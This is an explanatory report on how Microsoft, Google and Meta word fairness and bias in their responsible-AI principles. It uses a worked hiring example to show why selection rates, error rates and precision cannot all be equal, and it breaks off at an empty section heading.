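# Fairness, inclusion and bias detection in the responsible-AI principles of large technology companies

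## What are responsible-AI principles, and what can "fair" mean in them?

Technology companies use the term "responsible AI" for their policies and work to make AI systems fair, safe, private, transparent and accountable. The most visible part of that work is a short public list of principles, which some companies call pillars. Each principle briefly states a value that the company says guides its AI work. For instance, Microsoft's current principles page describes transparency with the sentence "AI systems should be understandable." Nearly every list mentions fairness, inclusion or bias.

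In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) examined the gap between company principles and company practice. They judged that such principles are often vague, open to many readings and hard to translate into everyday work. An engineer told that a hiring model must be fair does not yet know what to measure, or how large a difference between groups is too large.

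### Where the lists came from

Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI* dates the company's first set of principles to 2016. These grew into the six published in *The Future Computed* in January 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusivity, transparency, and accountability. Google published its own list in June 2018, and its *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* described the list as a charter for how the company develops AI and which applications it will pursue. Schiff and colleagues counted more than 20 firms that had such a document by 2019, including IBM, Salesforce and Workday.

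Public bodies followed in 2019. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted principles on AI, and an expert group appointed by the European Commission issued its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. Facebook (2021), since renamed Meta, wrote that these two texts had "heavily influenced" its five pillars of responsible AI, and that it had helped to develop the OECD principles. Companies and public bodies therefore influenced each other, so the strong likeness between their lists is poor evidence that they reached the same principles independently.

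The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field from Stanford University's HAI institute, still cites both 2019 documents for its definition of fairness, which refers to preventing "unjustified discrimination and systematic disadvantage". Most disagreement about fairness in AI is over which differences between groups count as "unjustified".

### From a principle down to a product

Companies write further documents and build software to make a principle usable. Microsoft has published enough of its own for a reader to trace one promise from principle to software.

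An internal standard turns the public principle of fairness into steps that product teams must follow. Microsoft wrote its first standard in 2019 and later published the second version, the Responsible AI Standard v2 (Microsoft, 2022), which has 17 goals, most of them with numbered requirements. For a system that affects who gets a job or a loan, a team must name the demographic groups at risk (people who share a trait such as sex, race, age or disability, or a combination of traits), choose a metric, set a maximum gap between groups and measure the gap before release. Microsoft recommends measuring it with tools such as Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit that computes differences between groups. The team must then document any remaining gap for customers, in a published Transparency Note if the product is a platform that outside customers build on.

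The last layer is the annual report on the whole programme. In the *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, Microsoft counts more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", its category for systems that call for extra oversight, and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI features and products between July 2025 and June 2026. The report also describes a re-engineered Standard, with separate chapters for developing and deploying AI, so the 2022 text is no longer current. The counts are evidence that reviews take place, but they don't measure the gap between groups in any one product. A customer who wants that figure has to look for it in the product's own documentation.

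All of this machinery depends on somebody having decided what the gap is a gap in.

### Three kinds of harm

A hiring product that interviews applicants by video, ranks them and writes a short summary of each can harm a group in three ways. If its speech recognition garbles some accents more than others, it does a quality-of-service harm, meaning that it works less well for one group than for another. If its ranking keeps members of one group from getting jobs, it does an allocation harm, giving that group fewer opportunities or resources. If its summaries call women supportive and men decisive when their records are similar, it does a representational harm, meaning that its output stereotypes, demeans or leaves out a group. These harms can occur together and worsen one another. For example, a garbled transcript may well lower an applicant's rank.

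The 2022 Standard has a separate fairness goal for each of these harms. The Fairlearn toolkit's *Fairness in Machine Learning* uses nearly the same scheme, but splits representational harm into stereotyping and erasure. Its example of erasure is a text generator that returns nothing when a user asks about female scientists of the 1800s. It defines unfairness by its effect on people rather than by causes or intentions, because the usual causes (prejudice in the training data, too few data points about some group, the design of the system) overlap and are hard to tell apart.

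Fairlearn's developers say it applies best to harms of allocation and quality of service because those are the easiest to measure. Microsoft conceded in 2022 that methods for reducing stereotyping and erasure lagged behind those for other harms. As a result, most of the mathematics of fairness, including everything in the hiring case below, concerns decisions and errors, and is little help in judging whether a paragraph about an applicant is demeaning.

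### Two senses of "bias"

Many companies promise to detect or reduce bias, a word with both a neutral and a moral sense. *Algorithmic bias*, by the philosophers Fazelpour and Danks (2021), starts from the neutral sense, a systematic deviation from some norm or standard. The kind of bias depends on the standard. The paper's running example is a university's model for predicting which students will succeed. The model is statistically biased if its predictions depart systematically from the records of past students, and morally biased if they depend in an illegitimate way on a student's gender.

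Statistical bias and unfairness do not imply each other. Suppose racism at a university has held minority students back. A model that faithfully reproduces the university's records has no statistical bias relative to them, but it will rate future minority students lower because of how the university treated earlier ones. A model built to depart from the records to correct for this is statistically biased but may be fairer.

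In company usage, bias detection means measuring whether a system's decisions, errors or outputs differ between groups. The standard is equality between the groups, which software can check. Deciding whether a difference is wrong requires an argument about where it came from and what it does to people. A measured difference is a good reason to investigate because, as Stinson (2025) argues in *Conceptual Issues in Algorithmic Bias*, morally important bias can result from statistical bias. Facebook carefully described its internal tool as a way to find "certain forms of potential statistical bias". Fairlearn's developers avoid the word "bias" altogether when they describe what their software does.

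### A hiring case

Suppose an employer uses a model to screen applicants and, unrealistically, everyone can later find out which applicants were qualified. Four quantities then describe how the model treated a group.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out fairness criteria that compare a model's results across groups. Statistical parity (or demographic parity) requires equal selection rates, meaning that the model accepts the same share of each group. Error rate balance (or equalized odds) requires both error rates to be equal across groups. These are the false negative rate, which is the share of qualified people whom the model wrongly rejects, and the false positive rate, which is the share of unqualified people whom it wrongly accepts. Predictive parity requires equal precision, which is the share of those selected who are qualified.

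Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 are qualified in A and 20 in B. The model accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and accepted | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 5 | 8 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 24% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
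| Precision | 89% | 67% |

The hiring model's error rates are equal across the two groups, so group membership doesn't change a qualified applicant's chance of selection, or an unqualified applicant's. But the model selects 45 people from A and 24 from B, a difference of 21 percentage points and a ratio of 0.53. That ratio is far below the threshold of 0.8 in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment discrimination law. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) summarises the rule as counting a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's as evidence of adverse impact.

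Precision, a third measure, differs between the groups. One in nine people selected from A is unqualified, compared with one in three from B. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out that when the same score means different things in two groups, whoever acts on the scores has a clear incentive to treat the groups differently. A recruiter who learns that a third of B's selected candidates are unqualified may start to discount them all, including the 16 who are qualified.

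### Why the numbers come apart

The model behaves identically towards the two groups. The only thing that differs is the share of qualified applicants, which statisticians call the base rate. Write $p$ for it. The selection rate is then

$$0.8\,p + 0.1\,(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.7\,p,$$

which gives 0.45 for A and 0.24 for B. The gap between the groups is 0.7 times the gap in base rates, or $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. The factor 0.7 is the difference between the model's acceptance of qualified people and its acceptance of unqualified people, so it measures how well the model tells them apart. With equal error rates, then, the selection gap can vanish in only two ways. Either the base rates are the same, or the factor is zero and the model is useless.

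Precision falls in B for a related reason. B has 80 unqualified applicants on whom the model can make its 10% of mistakes, and only 20 qualified ones from whom it can collect its 80% of successes. Chouldechova gives the general relation, with FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV ("positive predictive value") for precision:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

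For A the right-hand side is $1 \times 0.125 \times 0.8$, and for B it is $0.25 \times 0.5 \times 0.8$. Both equal 0.10. If $p$ differs between two groups but the error rates are the same, precision must also differ, unless the model makes no mistakes.

The table below shows attempts to repair the case by changing which of the same 200 applicants the employer selects. Each cell gives the figure for A first.

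| Outcome | Selected | Qualified but rejected | Unqualified but accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45 / 24 | 20% / 20% | 10% / 10% | 89% / 67% |
| Precision made equal | 45 / 18 | 20% / 20% | 10% / 2.5% | 89% / 89% |
| Selection and precision made equal | 20 / 20 | 68% / 20% | 8% / 5% | 80% / 80% |
| Perfect model | 50 / 20 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

The second row equalises precision while keeping qualified people's chances of selection the same in both groups. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that these two conditions can always be met together, but that false positive rates will then be unequal. Here, meeting both would also require a model that sorts B's applicants more accurately than A's, and B would get even fewer places. In the third row, selection rates and precision both match, but two thirds of A's qualified applicants are rejected. The perfect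 model removes every difference in errors and precision, yet its selection ratio is 0.40, worse than the original's 0.53. Better accuracy does not equalise selection rates when the groups really do differ in the share of qualified people.

If the employer selects from A and B at the same rate, anywhere between 20% and 50%, it must turn away qualified people from A, take unqualified people from B, or both. These mistakes total at least 30 among the 200 people. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) cites the general result that, when base rates are unequal, any classifier that satisfies statistical parity makes large errors on at least one group.

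If two groups differ in their share of qualified people, and the model is useful but imperfect, then selection rates, error rates and precision cannot all be equal. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a stronger version for scores. No useful, imperfect score can satisfy even two of these three conditions: equal selection rates at every cutoff, equal error rates at every cutoff, and the same meaning for every score in both groups. The third row of the table is not a counterexample, because a rejection there means something different in each group. Of the 80 people rejected from A, 34 were qualified, compared with 4 of the 80 rejected from B.

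### An old quarrel

Smola and Smola recount that researchers first ran into this problem in the 1960s and 1970s, when they tried to define fairness for educational and employment tests. It arose again in 2016 over COMPAS, a program used in US courts to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the program had labelled Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from the data that ProPublica had collected in Broward County, Florida, and found support for both claims. Of these defendants, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended. Because these rates were so far apart, a high-risk label that was equally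 accurate for both groups was bound to produce different error rates for them.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar theorem for probability scores, with the same two exceptions of perfect prediction and equal base rates. Their proof does not depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to human judges and recruiters as much as to software. An employer in the hiring case cannot avoid the problem by going back to a panel of managers.

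### How much the result settles

The "impossibility theorem" rules out less than its name suggests, partly because near-equality is often achievable. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports a 2023 empirical study which found that several measures can be roughly equal at once, and more easily as models improve. This fits the approximate version of the theorem that Kleinberg and colleagues proved, in which near-equality requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. If base rates were 2 points apart, the hiring model's selection rates would differ by 1.4 points, which few people would dispute, but a 30-point gap in base rates would create a real conflict between the measures.

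The base rates are also open to question. The theorems treat them as fixed, but *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops that assumption, since people may respond to how a system treats them. Members of B might train for a job once they see that the employer hires people like them. It also matters who decided that only 20 of B's applicants were qualified. Fazelpour and Danks describe how the outcome a model learns to predict can itself be a biased measurement, for example when it rests on informal human assessments. If "qualified" means "a past manager rated such people highly", the gap between 50 and 20 may partly reflect the managers' prejudices, and equal error rates measured against those ratings are much weaker evidence of fairness than they seem.

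Adjusting the data does not reliably help. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites work by Sariola and colleagues (2026), who resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. The traditional measures then appeared to reach parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they measured it with data from audit studies.

A deeper objection is that the theorem concerns statistics, whereas fairness is a social and ethical concept, as Chouldechova herself says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* quotes Green and Hu, who say that calling such a conflict an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". The maxim that like cases deserve like treatment does not settle which statistical measure to use, because "like" can mean equally qualified, which favours equal error rates, or equally scored,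 which favours equal precision.

Philosophers have defended both sides. Hedden holds that a score must carry the same evidence in every group. Babic and Johnson King ask whether the decision-maker cares equally about each group, and judge this by the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In the hiring case, the model wrongly accepts 5 people and wrongly rejects 10 in A, a ratio of 1 to 2. In B it wrongly accepts 8 and wrongly rejects 4, a ratio of 2 to 1. By this test the model appears to disadvantage A, even though its selection rates suggested that it disadvantaged B.

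Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair. Each criterion compares the average of some quantity across the two groups. If the groups' data differ at all, some quantity not on the checklist will have unequal averages, even when base rates are equal. The proof supports what Facebook said when it announced its pillars, that fairness "can't simply be reduced to a number or a checklist".

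Someone therefore has to choose among the measures, and the sensible choice depends on the decision being made. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* reports that some authors relax the measures until they are compatible, while others rank them. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates are well suited to employment and admissions, where the law may even require them, but hard to justify for predictions of crime. Microsoft made the same choice for hiring in its 2022 Standard, whose allocation goal concerns the rates at which groups receive resources such as jobs and loans. Under that goal, the team behind the hiring model would have to record its 21-point gap, try to shrink it, and document any "justifiable factors" behind what remained. Microsoft left the team to decide how large a gap to allow and what counts as justifiable.

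## What do the large technology companies say about fairness?

Microsoft, Google and Meta all mention fairness or bias in their principles, but none specifies whether to measure fairness by selection rates, error rates or precision. The wording can still favour one measure over another, and each company has published several slightly inconsistent versions.

Microsoft has published at least three statements about fairness. The shortest is in *Principles and approach*, the page that presents its six principles. A longer one is in *What is responsible AI?*, a support page for customers. The most specific is in *Identify guiding principles for responsible AI*, a training unit for organisations drawing up their own principles.

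Google published its *AI Principles* in 2018 and replaced them in February 2025 with a text now published as *Our AI Principles*. Meta's wording goes back to the pillars that Facebook announced in June 2021. Meta's later values page, *Responsible AI*, repeats the main promise, but Meta's current page introducing its AI work gives only the pillars' names.

The table compares these eight texts. For undated pages, the last column gives a month in which the company displayed that wording.

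| Text | Heading | Key phrase | Verb | What must be fair | Traits named | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, principles page | Fairness | "treat all people fairly" | "should" | Treatment | None | September 2026 |
| Microsoft, support page | Fairness | "ensure quality of service, resource availability" | "aims to" | Performance, outcomes and stereotyping | "Demographics, culture, or other factors" | August 2026 |
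| Microsoft, training unit | Fairness | "avoid affecting similarly situated groups of people in different ways" | "should" | Treatment | None | June 2024 |
| Google, current | None of its own | "avoid unfair bias" | "employing" safeguards to avoid it | Not specified | None | Adopted February 2025, unchanged in August 2026 |
| Google, original | Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias | "avoid unjust impacts on people" | "will seek to" | Outcomes | Race, ethnicity, gender, nationality, income, sexual orientation, ability, political or religious belief | 2018 |
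| Meta, current introduction | Fairness & Inclusion | The heading alone | "adhere to" | Not specified | None | March 2026 |
| Meta, values page | One of its "core values" | "work equally well for all people" | "should" | Treatment and performance | None | April 2024 |
| Facebook, five pillars | Fairness & Inclusion | "treat everyone fairly and work equally well for all people" | "believe" and "should" | Treatment and performance | None | June 2021 |

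### Should, aim, seek, believe

A principle's wording affects what would count as breaking it. In Microsoft's shortest version of its fairness principle, the subject is "AI systems", and Microsoft introduces all six of its principles as ones that "we believe should guide AI development and use", which covers everyone's AI. A biased Microsoft product would fall short of the principle, but Microsoft doesn't promise in that sentence to prevent this. In the version on its support page, the company is the subject, and it "aims to" design fair systems.

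On bias, Google's 2018 principles used the words "seek to avoid", which promise only an attempt. An unfair product would not have broken that promise, provided that Google had tried to avoid the unfairness. The same document was firmer elsewhere, saying that Google "will incorporate" its privacy principles and "will not design or deploy" AI in four areas, including weapons. A single weapon would have been enough to break the <q>will not design or deploy</q> promise.

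Facebook softened its sentence twice, with "we believe" and "should". Meta uses the firmest verb in the table on its current page, where it says it "adheres to" its principles. But the page gives those principles as five headings, and the heading "Fairness & Inclusion" doesn't explain what adhering to it would involve.

Soft verbs such as "seek to" may simply be honest, because the impossibility results often rule out equality on every measure in every product. Those results don't prevent a company from promising that a product team will choose a measure, state which one it chose and publish the gap, but none of the eight texts contains that promise.

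The companies' principles also differ in whom they protect. Google's 2018 text concerned "impacts on people", which covers anyone a system affects. Meta's values page concerns people "using our products". Microsoft follows its principle by asking how a system could fairly distribute things such as opportunities among "the humans who use it". In the hiring case, the recruiter uses the model, and the applicants may never see it. Microsoft surely did not mean to exclude the applicants, since its 2022 Standard applies to systems that affect who gets a job or a loan, but the principles page does not clarify this.

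### Microsoft and the "similarly situated"

The principle that "AI systems should treat all people fairly" rules out almost nothing by itself, because people can agree with it whether they think fairness means equal selection rates or equal error rates.

In its training unit, Microsoft writes that AI systems should avoid affecting "similarly situated groups" in different ways. In medicine, lending and employment, for example, a system should make the same recommendation to everyone with similar symptoms, financial circumstances or professional qualifications. Microsoft applies the old maxim that like cases deserve like treatment and specifies what makes cases alike, such as similar qualifications in hiring.

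The hiring model from the earlier example does well on this test, at least at the group level, because its error rates are the same for both groups. The 21-point gap in selection rates does not violate the test, because half of A's applicants are qualified but only a fifth of B's are, so the groups as wholes are not similarly situated.

However, Microsoft's sentence is about groups while its examples are about "everyone", and the difference affects whether the model counts as fair. The model rejects 10 of the 50 qualified applicants in group A and 4 of the 20 in group B. These rejected applicants have the same qualifications as the qualified applicants it accepts from their group. If similar individuals must get the same recommendation, the model fails within each group, even though its error rates match across the two.

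The only useful model that would pass is the perfect one, which widens the gap in selection rates from 21 points to 30. Yet under the allocation goal in the 2022 Standard, teams were supposed to record that gap and try to shrink it. A team that followed the training unit exactly would widen the gap instead, and would have to argue that the difference in qualifications was one of the "justifiable factors" the Standard allowed. That argument might succeed, but the case would then depend on what counts as justifiable, which the phrase "similarly situated" doesn't settle.

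In the lending example, if past discrimination left one group with lower savings, a lender that treats everyone in the same financial circumstances alike will refuse more people from that group and so carry the old disadvantage into the new loans. Fazelpour and Danks made the same point about a university whose records reflect its own racism. In the medical example, giving the same recommendation to two patients with similar symptoms could be unfair, because they may need different treatment due to age or sex.

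On its support page, Microsoft instead aims for quality of service, resource availability and less stereotyping, which correspond to the three fairness goals in the 2022 Standard. Of the three wordings, this is the closest to something an engineer could work from, but it oddly leaves out the comparison between groups. A speech recogniser could give everybody acceptable service and still work much better for one accent than another. It is also unclear whether the traits apply to service and resources, because they come at the end of the sentence, after stereotyping.

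Microsoft's principles page gives no test for fairness, but its training unit gives one based on similar cases. The unit also advises asking whether the system will work equally for everyone, checking where the data came from, and recruiting a design team with varied backgrounds. Its advice that decisions that use AI "should always be paired with human review" is unusually strict. Review may well catch errors, but it can't remove the conflict between fairness measures, which Kleinberg and colleagues showed also holds for human judges.

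Microsoft's principles page also links to four case studies of responsible AI from the company's 2026 transparency report. Two concern memory for AI assistants and agents, one a small model that operates a computer, and one a feature that carries out tasks on the web. In its summaries, Microsoft writes about privacy, security, testing and prompt injection (attacks that hide instructions in material the AI reads). None of the four summaries mentions fairness, the first principle on the page, so they give the reader no example of how Microsoft applies it. This omission is weak evidence about the company's priorities, since a memory feature raises obvious privacy questions and a hiring tool would have raised others.

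### Meta and products that "work equally well"

Facebook's 2021 pillar combined fair treatment with equal performance. Equal performance is easier to test. Facebook gave the example of the Smart Camera in Portal, its video-calling device, which uses AI to keep people in focus. The company had worked to make the camera accurate "regardless of apparent skin tone or gender presentation". A tester can check whether the camera does "work equally well" by comparing how often it fails to focus on people with darker and lighter skin.

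The phrase is much less clear for a model that makes decisions. In group A, the hiring model correctly accepts 40 people and correctly rejects 45, so it is right about 85 of 100. In group B, it correctly accepts 16 and correctly rejects 72, so it is right about 88 of 100. The model works slightly better for B by overall accuracy, equally well for both groups by error rates, and worse for B by precision.

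One difficulty is that people can mean different things by "work". The pillar concerns "all people", and a hiring product affects both employers and applicants. An employer who wants to know whether selected candidates can do the job will look at precision, while a qualified applicant will care about the chance of being wrongly rejected.

A company could also achieve equality by making its product worse for some users. If a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for one accent and 15% for another, the company could add errors for the first group until both rates were 15%. Nobody at Facebook suggested this, and the word "well" presumably excludes it, but the pillar sets no minimum standard for how well a product must work.

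Facebook knowingly left the meaning of fairness open. Three months before it published its pillars, Facebook (2021) wrote that experts had identified dozens of definitions of fairness, many of them mathematically incompatible, and described fairness as "a process, not simply a property of a system". In the pillars post, it added that what fairness means "will often be unclear and contested" and can depend on the product. It said it therefore consulted outside experts, people from underrepresented communities and its own employees.

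This is right as a comment on the mathematics, but it has a drawback as a promise, because a company that treats fairness as a process can respond to a measured gap by saying that it held the consultations. A sensible way to combine the two halves of Facebook's position is to treat a large unexplained gap as a good reason to think that a product does not work equally well for everyone, but not to treat the absence of measured gaps as proof that it is fair. As Smola and Smola showed, any finite checklist leaves some difference unmeasured.

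By April 2024, Meta's values page went further than the pillar by addressing outcomes. It repeated the sentence about products working equally well, but also described "equitable access to information about important life opportunities, like jobs, credit, and housing" as a critical aspect of fairness. Meta's concern was advertising. Its policies already prohibited advertisers from using its ad products to discriminate, but the company acknowledged that an advert with neutral targeting could still reach some demographic groups more than others, because of people's interests, their activity on the platform or competition in the ad auctions.

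An ad auction can show a job advert to fewer women than men even when the employer bids equally for both. In an invented example, an employer bids the same amount to reach each of 1,000 women and 1,000 men. Other advertisers want the women more and outbid the employer for 600 of them but only 400 of the men, so the advert reaches 400 women and 600 men. Everyone is in a sense treated the same, because the employer's bid and the auction rules are the same for all, but women are two thirds as likely as men to see the advert. Meta regarded such differences as a fairness problem and wrote that it had developed a machine learning method to distribute ads more equitably.

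The same page describes a team that Meta assembled in 2022 to study and reduce "problematic content associations" in its systems, which is work on representational harm. Unlike the 2021 pillar, the page also discusses the difficulty of finding out whether a system treats groups differently. Doing so requires knowing who belongs to which group, and Meta points out that such data is not always available and that collecting it can raise privacy concerns. The 2024 page is written in plain language, covers all three kinds of harm and the difficulty of measuring them, and is Meta's fullest public statement on fairness in AI.

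### Do Meta's pillars still exist?

As of March 2026, Meta said it adheres to its "core principles" and listed the same five pillars as in 2021, with "Fairness & Inclusion" second, but it no longer explained fairness alongside them. The closest thing to a definition on the page is a belief that everyone should have "equitable access to information, services, and opportunities". Access is different from performance, since a voice assistant could be available to everyone but understand only some of them.

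Meta has kept its responsible-AI text but broken up the team behind it. In its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*, the company said it would "continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team", whose work included fairness. News came soon afterwards that Meta was breaking up the team. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* accused the company of disregarding its pillars. It listed transparency, safety, privacy and accountability among those pillars, but not fairness.

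Meta continued to use the pillars in its *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), written for developers who build products on its Llama language models. The guide called fairness and inclusion "core to Meta's approach" and linked to the 2021 post. It advised developers to examine their training data for gender, racial, linguistic and cultural biases. It favoured making the data representative of the product's users over simply deleting problematic material, which can have unintended effects on model performance and later safety measures. The guide left developers to decide what counts as representative.

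Meta's newer safety documents are not mainly about fairness. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published in April with a safety report on the Muse Spark model, describes tests for severe risks and for misuse such as violence and crime. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers only catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological threats, cybersecurity and loss of control. The April statement mentions bias only in the sense of "ideological bias", which concerns political viewpoint rather than whether a product works equally well across demographic groups.

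Meta now publishes its most detailed accounts of how it tests a model before release in these documents, and they do not single out fairness between demographic groups as a risk. This does not show that Meta has given up on fairness. A framework about catastrophes has no particular reason to cover hiring adverts, and Meta describes the framework as complementing its other work.

Some of the substance has moved to Meta's human rights documents. Its *Human rights report* (2026), which covers 2025, lists equality and non-discrimination among eight main risks. The report's pages on responsible AI cover model safeguards, privacy and catastrophic risk, and do not name the pillars. Under equality, Meta reports that content in some languages and dialects is harder to moderate, a problem that would have fitted the 2021 pillar well. As part of its response, the company released speech recognition models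 for more than 1,600 languages, including 500 for which little data exists. This is an attempt to reduce a quality-of-service harm, but releasing a model for a language does not show that it works as well as the one for English.

Meta's *Corporate Human Rights Policy*, as it stood in August 2026, is more demanding than the pillars in one respect, because it states that the duty not to discriminate is necessary but not sufficient for real equality. The job advert in the auction illustrates this, since nobody discriminated and women still saw it less often. The policy also quotes the OECD's recommendation that those who build and use AI should respect values including non-discrimination, equality, diversity and fairness.

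The same policy describes a multi-disciplinary team that studies "fairness and inclusion concerns" in the AI used in "Facebook products". The description closely matches the old Responsible AI team. Meta may have handed the work to another group, or may never have updated the paragraph.

### Google's change from a heading to a clause

In 2018 Google listed seven objectives for AI. The second, after being "socially beneficial", was to avoid bias. It had its own heading, followed by three sentences totaling 59 words.

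Google's 2018 AI principles state that algorithms and datasets can "reflect, reinforce, or reduce unfair biases". The word "reduce" implies that not using AI isn't neutral, because the decisions an AI system would replace may already be biased. A comparison between a hiring system and a recruiter, for example, has to include the recruiter's prejudices.

Google then admitted that "distinguishing fair from unfair biases is not always simple" and that the distinction differs between cultures and societies. In effect, it said it had no general rule for separating the two. The phrase "unfair bias" implies that some bias is fair, if bias is taken in the neutral sense of a systematic difference. A hiring model that prefers qualified applicants is biased in that sense, but few people would object to it.

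In the last sentence, the company promised to try to avoid unjust impacts, particularly those related to "sensitive characteristics". It listed nine, counting political and religious belief separately. The list did not mention age, but the words "such as" meant that other traits could be included.

A list like this is useful because a hiring team would at least know to compare applicants by race, gender and ability, but it doesn't specify how to compare them. Even if each of the nine traits had only two values, they would combine into $2^9 = 512$ groups, and an employer with 200 applicants would have no one in most of them. The list also doesn't require a model to ignore these traits. One of them is income, which a lender can hardly avoid considering. The sentence ruled out only unjust impacts related to income, so the lender still had to decide which impacts were unjust.

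The three principles in Google's current text are bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Bias does not have its own heading or sentence. It comes up in the third of four points under the second principle, where Google writes of testing, monitoring and other measures meant to limit harm and "avoid unfair bias". Google has removed the list of traits and the admission that fair and unfair bias are hard to tell apart. The word "unfair" still implies that distinction, but the text gives no hint about how to draw it.

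In 2018 Google said what it would seek to avoid but not how. The new text is better in this respect because it names two specific actions, testing and monitoring. Google also now says that it uses human oversight and due diligence to align its work with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", which include non-discrimination. In 2018 it mentioned human rights only in the list of applications it would not pursue, and only to rule out technologies whose purpose was to violate them.

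Even so, the change affected substance as well as wording. Google's principles have always included a test of overall benefit. In 2018 Google wrote that it would go ahead where it believed the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks, and the current text has nearly the same sentence. Such a test adds up gains and losses across everyone, so a hiring product that saves employers a great deal of time but transcribes one minority's accent badly could pass easily, because the minority is small and the savings are large. Fairness concerns how those gains and losses are distributed. In 2018 a separate objective on bias came directly after the test of overall benefit, whereas the current text has only three words on bias.

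Readers who want to quote Google's *AI Principles* need to be careful about the version, because the 2018 document is no longer current. Its subtitle is "Objectives for building beneficial AI", while the PDF of the current text, which has the same title, is subtitled "Our approach to building beneficial AI". The current text already had the shorter bias clause in May 2025, and Google's own page had the same clause in August 2026.

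### Google's reasons, and what the press noticed

Google explained the revision on 4 February 2025 in a blog post, Google's *Responsible AI*, by Demis Hassabis, who heads its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. They argued that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. They noted that the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and several democracies had published frameworks that companies could look to. They also wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

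None of this explains why the passage on bias should shrink. The post does not mention bias, and it mentions equality only as one of the values that should guide democracies. The best candidate for an explanation is the point about common frameworks, since a company has less need to set out what fair AI requires if outside bodies now do so, but Hassabis and Manyika did not make that argument about bias. The growth in AI's use seems, if anything, a reason to say more about bias, because an unfair system with billions of users can harm more people than one in a laboratory.

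The revision also deleted the list of applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms, and the press focused on this more dramatic change. *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), an AFP story in Fortune, is entirely about the deletion and its political setting, a few weeks after Google's chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration. When AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred the agency to the blog post. SiliconANGLE (2025) and Quartz also concentrated on weapons and military AI.

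The emphasis on the weapons ban is understandable. Google had written the 2018 principles after its employees protested against its part in a Pentagon project on identifying targets, so the ban was the reason the document existed. A deleted ban is also easier to report than a shortened paragraph. But a reader who relied on AFP's report would not have learned that the text on bias had changed.

### What Google has written since

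In the same month as the principles, Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) described the rules that limit harmful output from its models, and added that the company prioritises "neutral and inclusive design principles, with a goal of minimizing unfair bias". Unlike "avoid", the word used in the principles, "minimizing" allows for some bias to remain, which is probably more realistic for a company whose models serve billions of people.

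In the 2025 report, Google also said its measurement of models focused on "safety, privacy, and security benchmarks". Its summary of the risks it tracks listed those three, along with transparency and accountability. Neither list mentioned bias. The report also reproduced the fields that a Google research paper had proposed in 2019 for model cards, the documents that describe a model's uses and limits. Those fields included demographic groups and "intersectional results", meaning results for combinations of traits. Google wrote that it had since adapted its cards to generative AI, and that they now assess usage, limitations, risks and mitigations, and ethical and safety considerations. Comparisons between demographic groups could fit under several of those labels, but none mentions them explicitly.

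Google's research on bias continued. The report's list of recent publications includes a toolbox for finding harms to health equity in large language models. The shorter principle is therefore better evidence of what the company was willing to put in the text outsiders would judge it by than of its researchers losing interest.

Google wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026) that its AI Principles continued to guide its work, and that the report would focus on AI agents and the risks of the most capable models. On a policy page, *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone*, Google notes that responsible AI has no widely accepted definition and offers its own, which is to reduce risks and to help improve people's lives. An unfair product could fail either part of this definition, though Google does not say so.

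In its 2026 report, Google describes a "commitment to equity". Its example is an AI system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The system is now helping to screen Aboriginal communities in rural Australia, where medical care is often hard to reach. Google uses "equity" here to mean that people who had gone without a service now receive it. Whether the system reads their scans as accurately as other people's is a separate question, which would have come up under the 2018 objective on bias.

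## How does inclusion differ from fairness, and what would each require?

Roughly, inclusion is about who can use a system and benefit from it, while fairness is about how its results compare between groups. A product can do well on one and badly on the other, as Google's eye-screening system would if it reached people who had gone without screening but read their scans less accurately than other people's.

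### The fairness wordings in the hiring case

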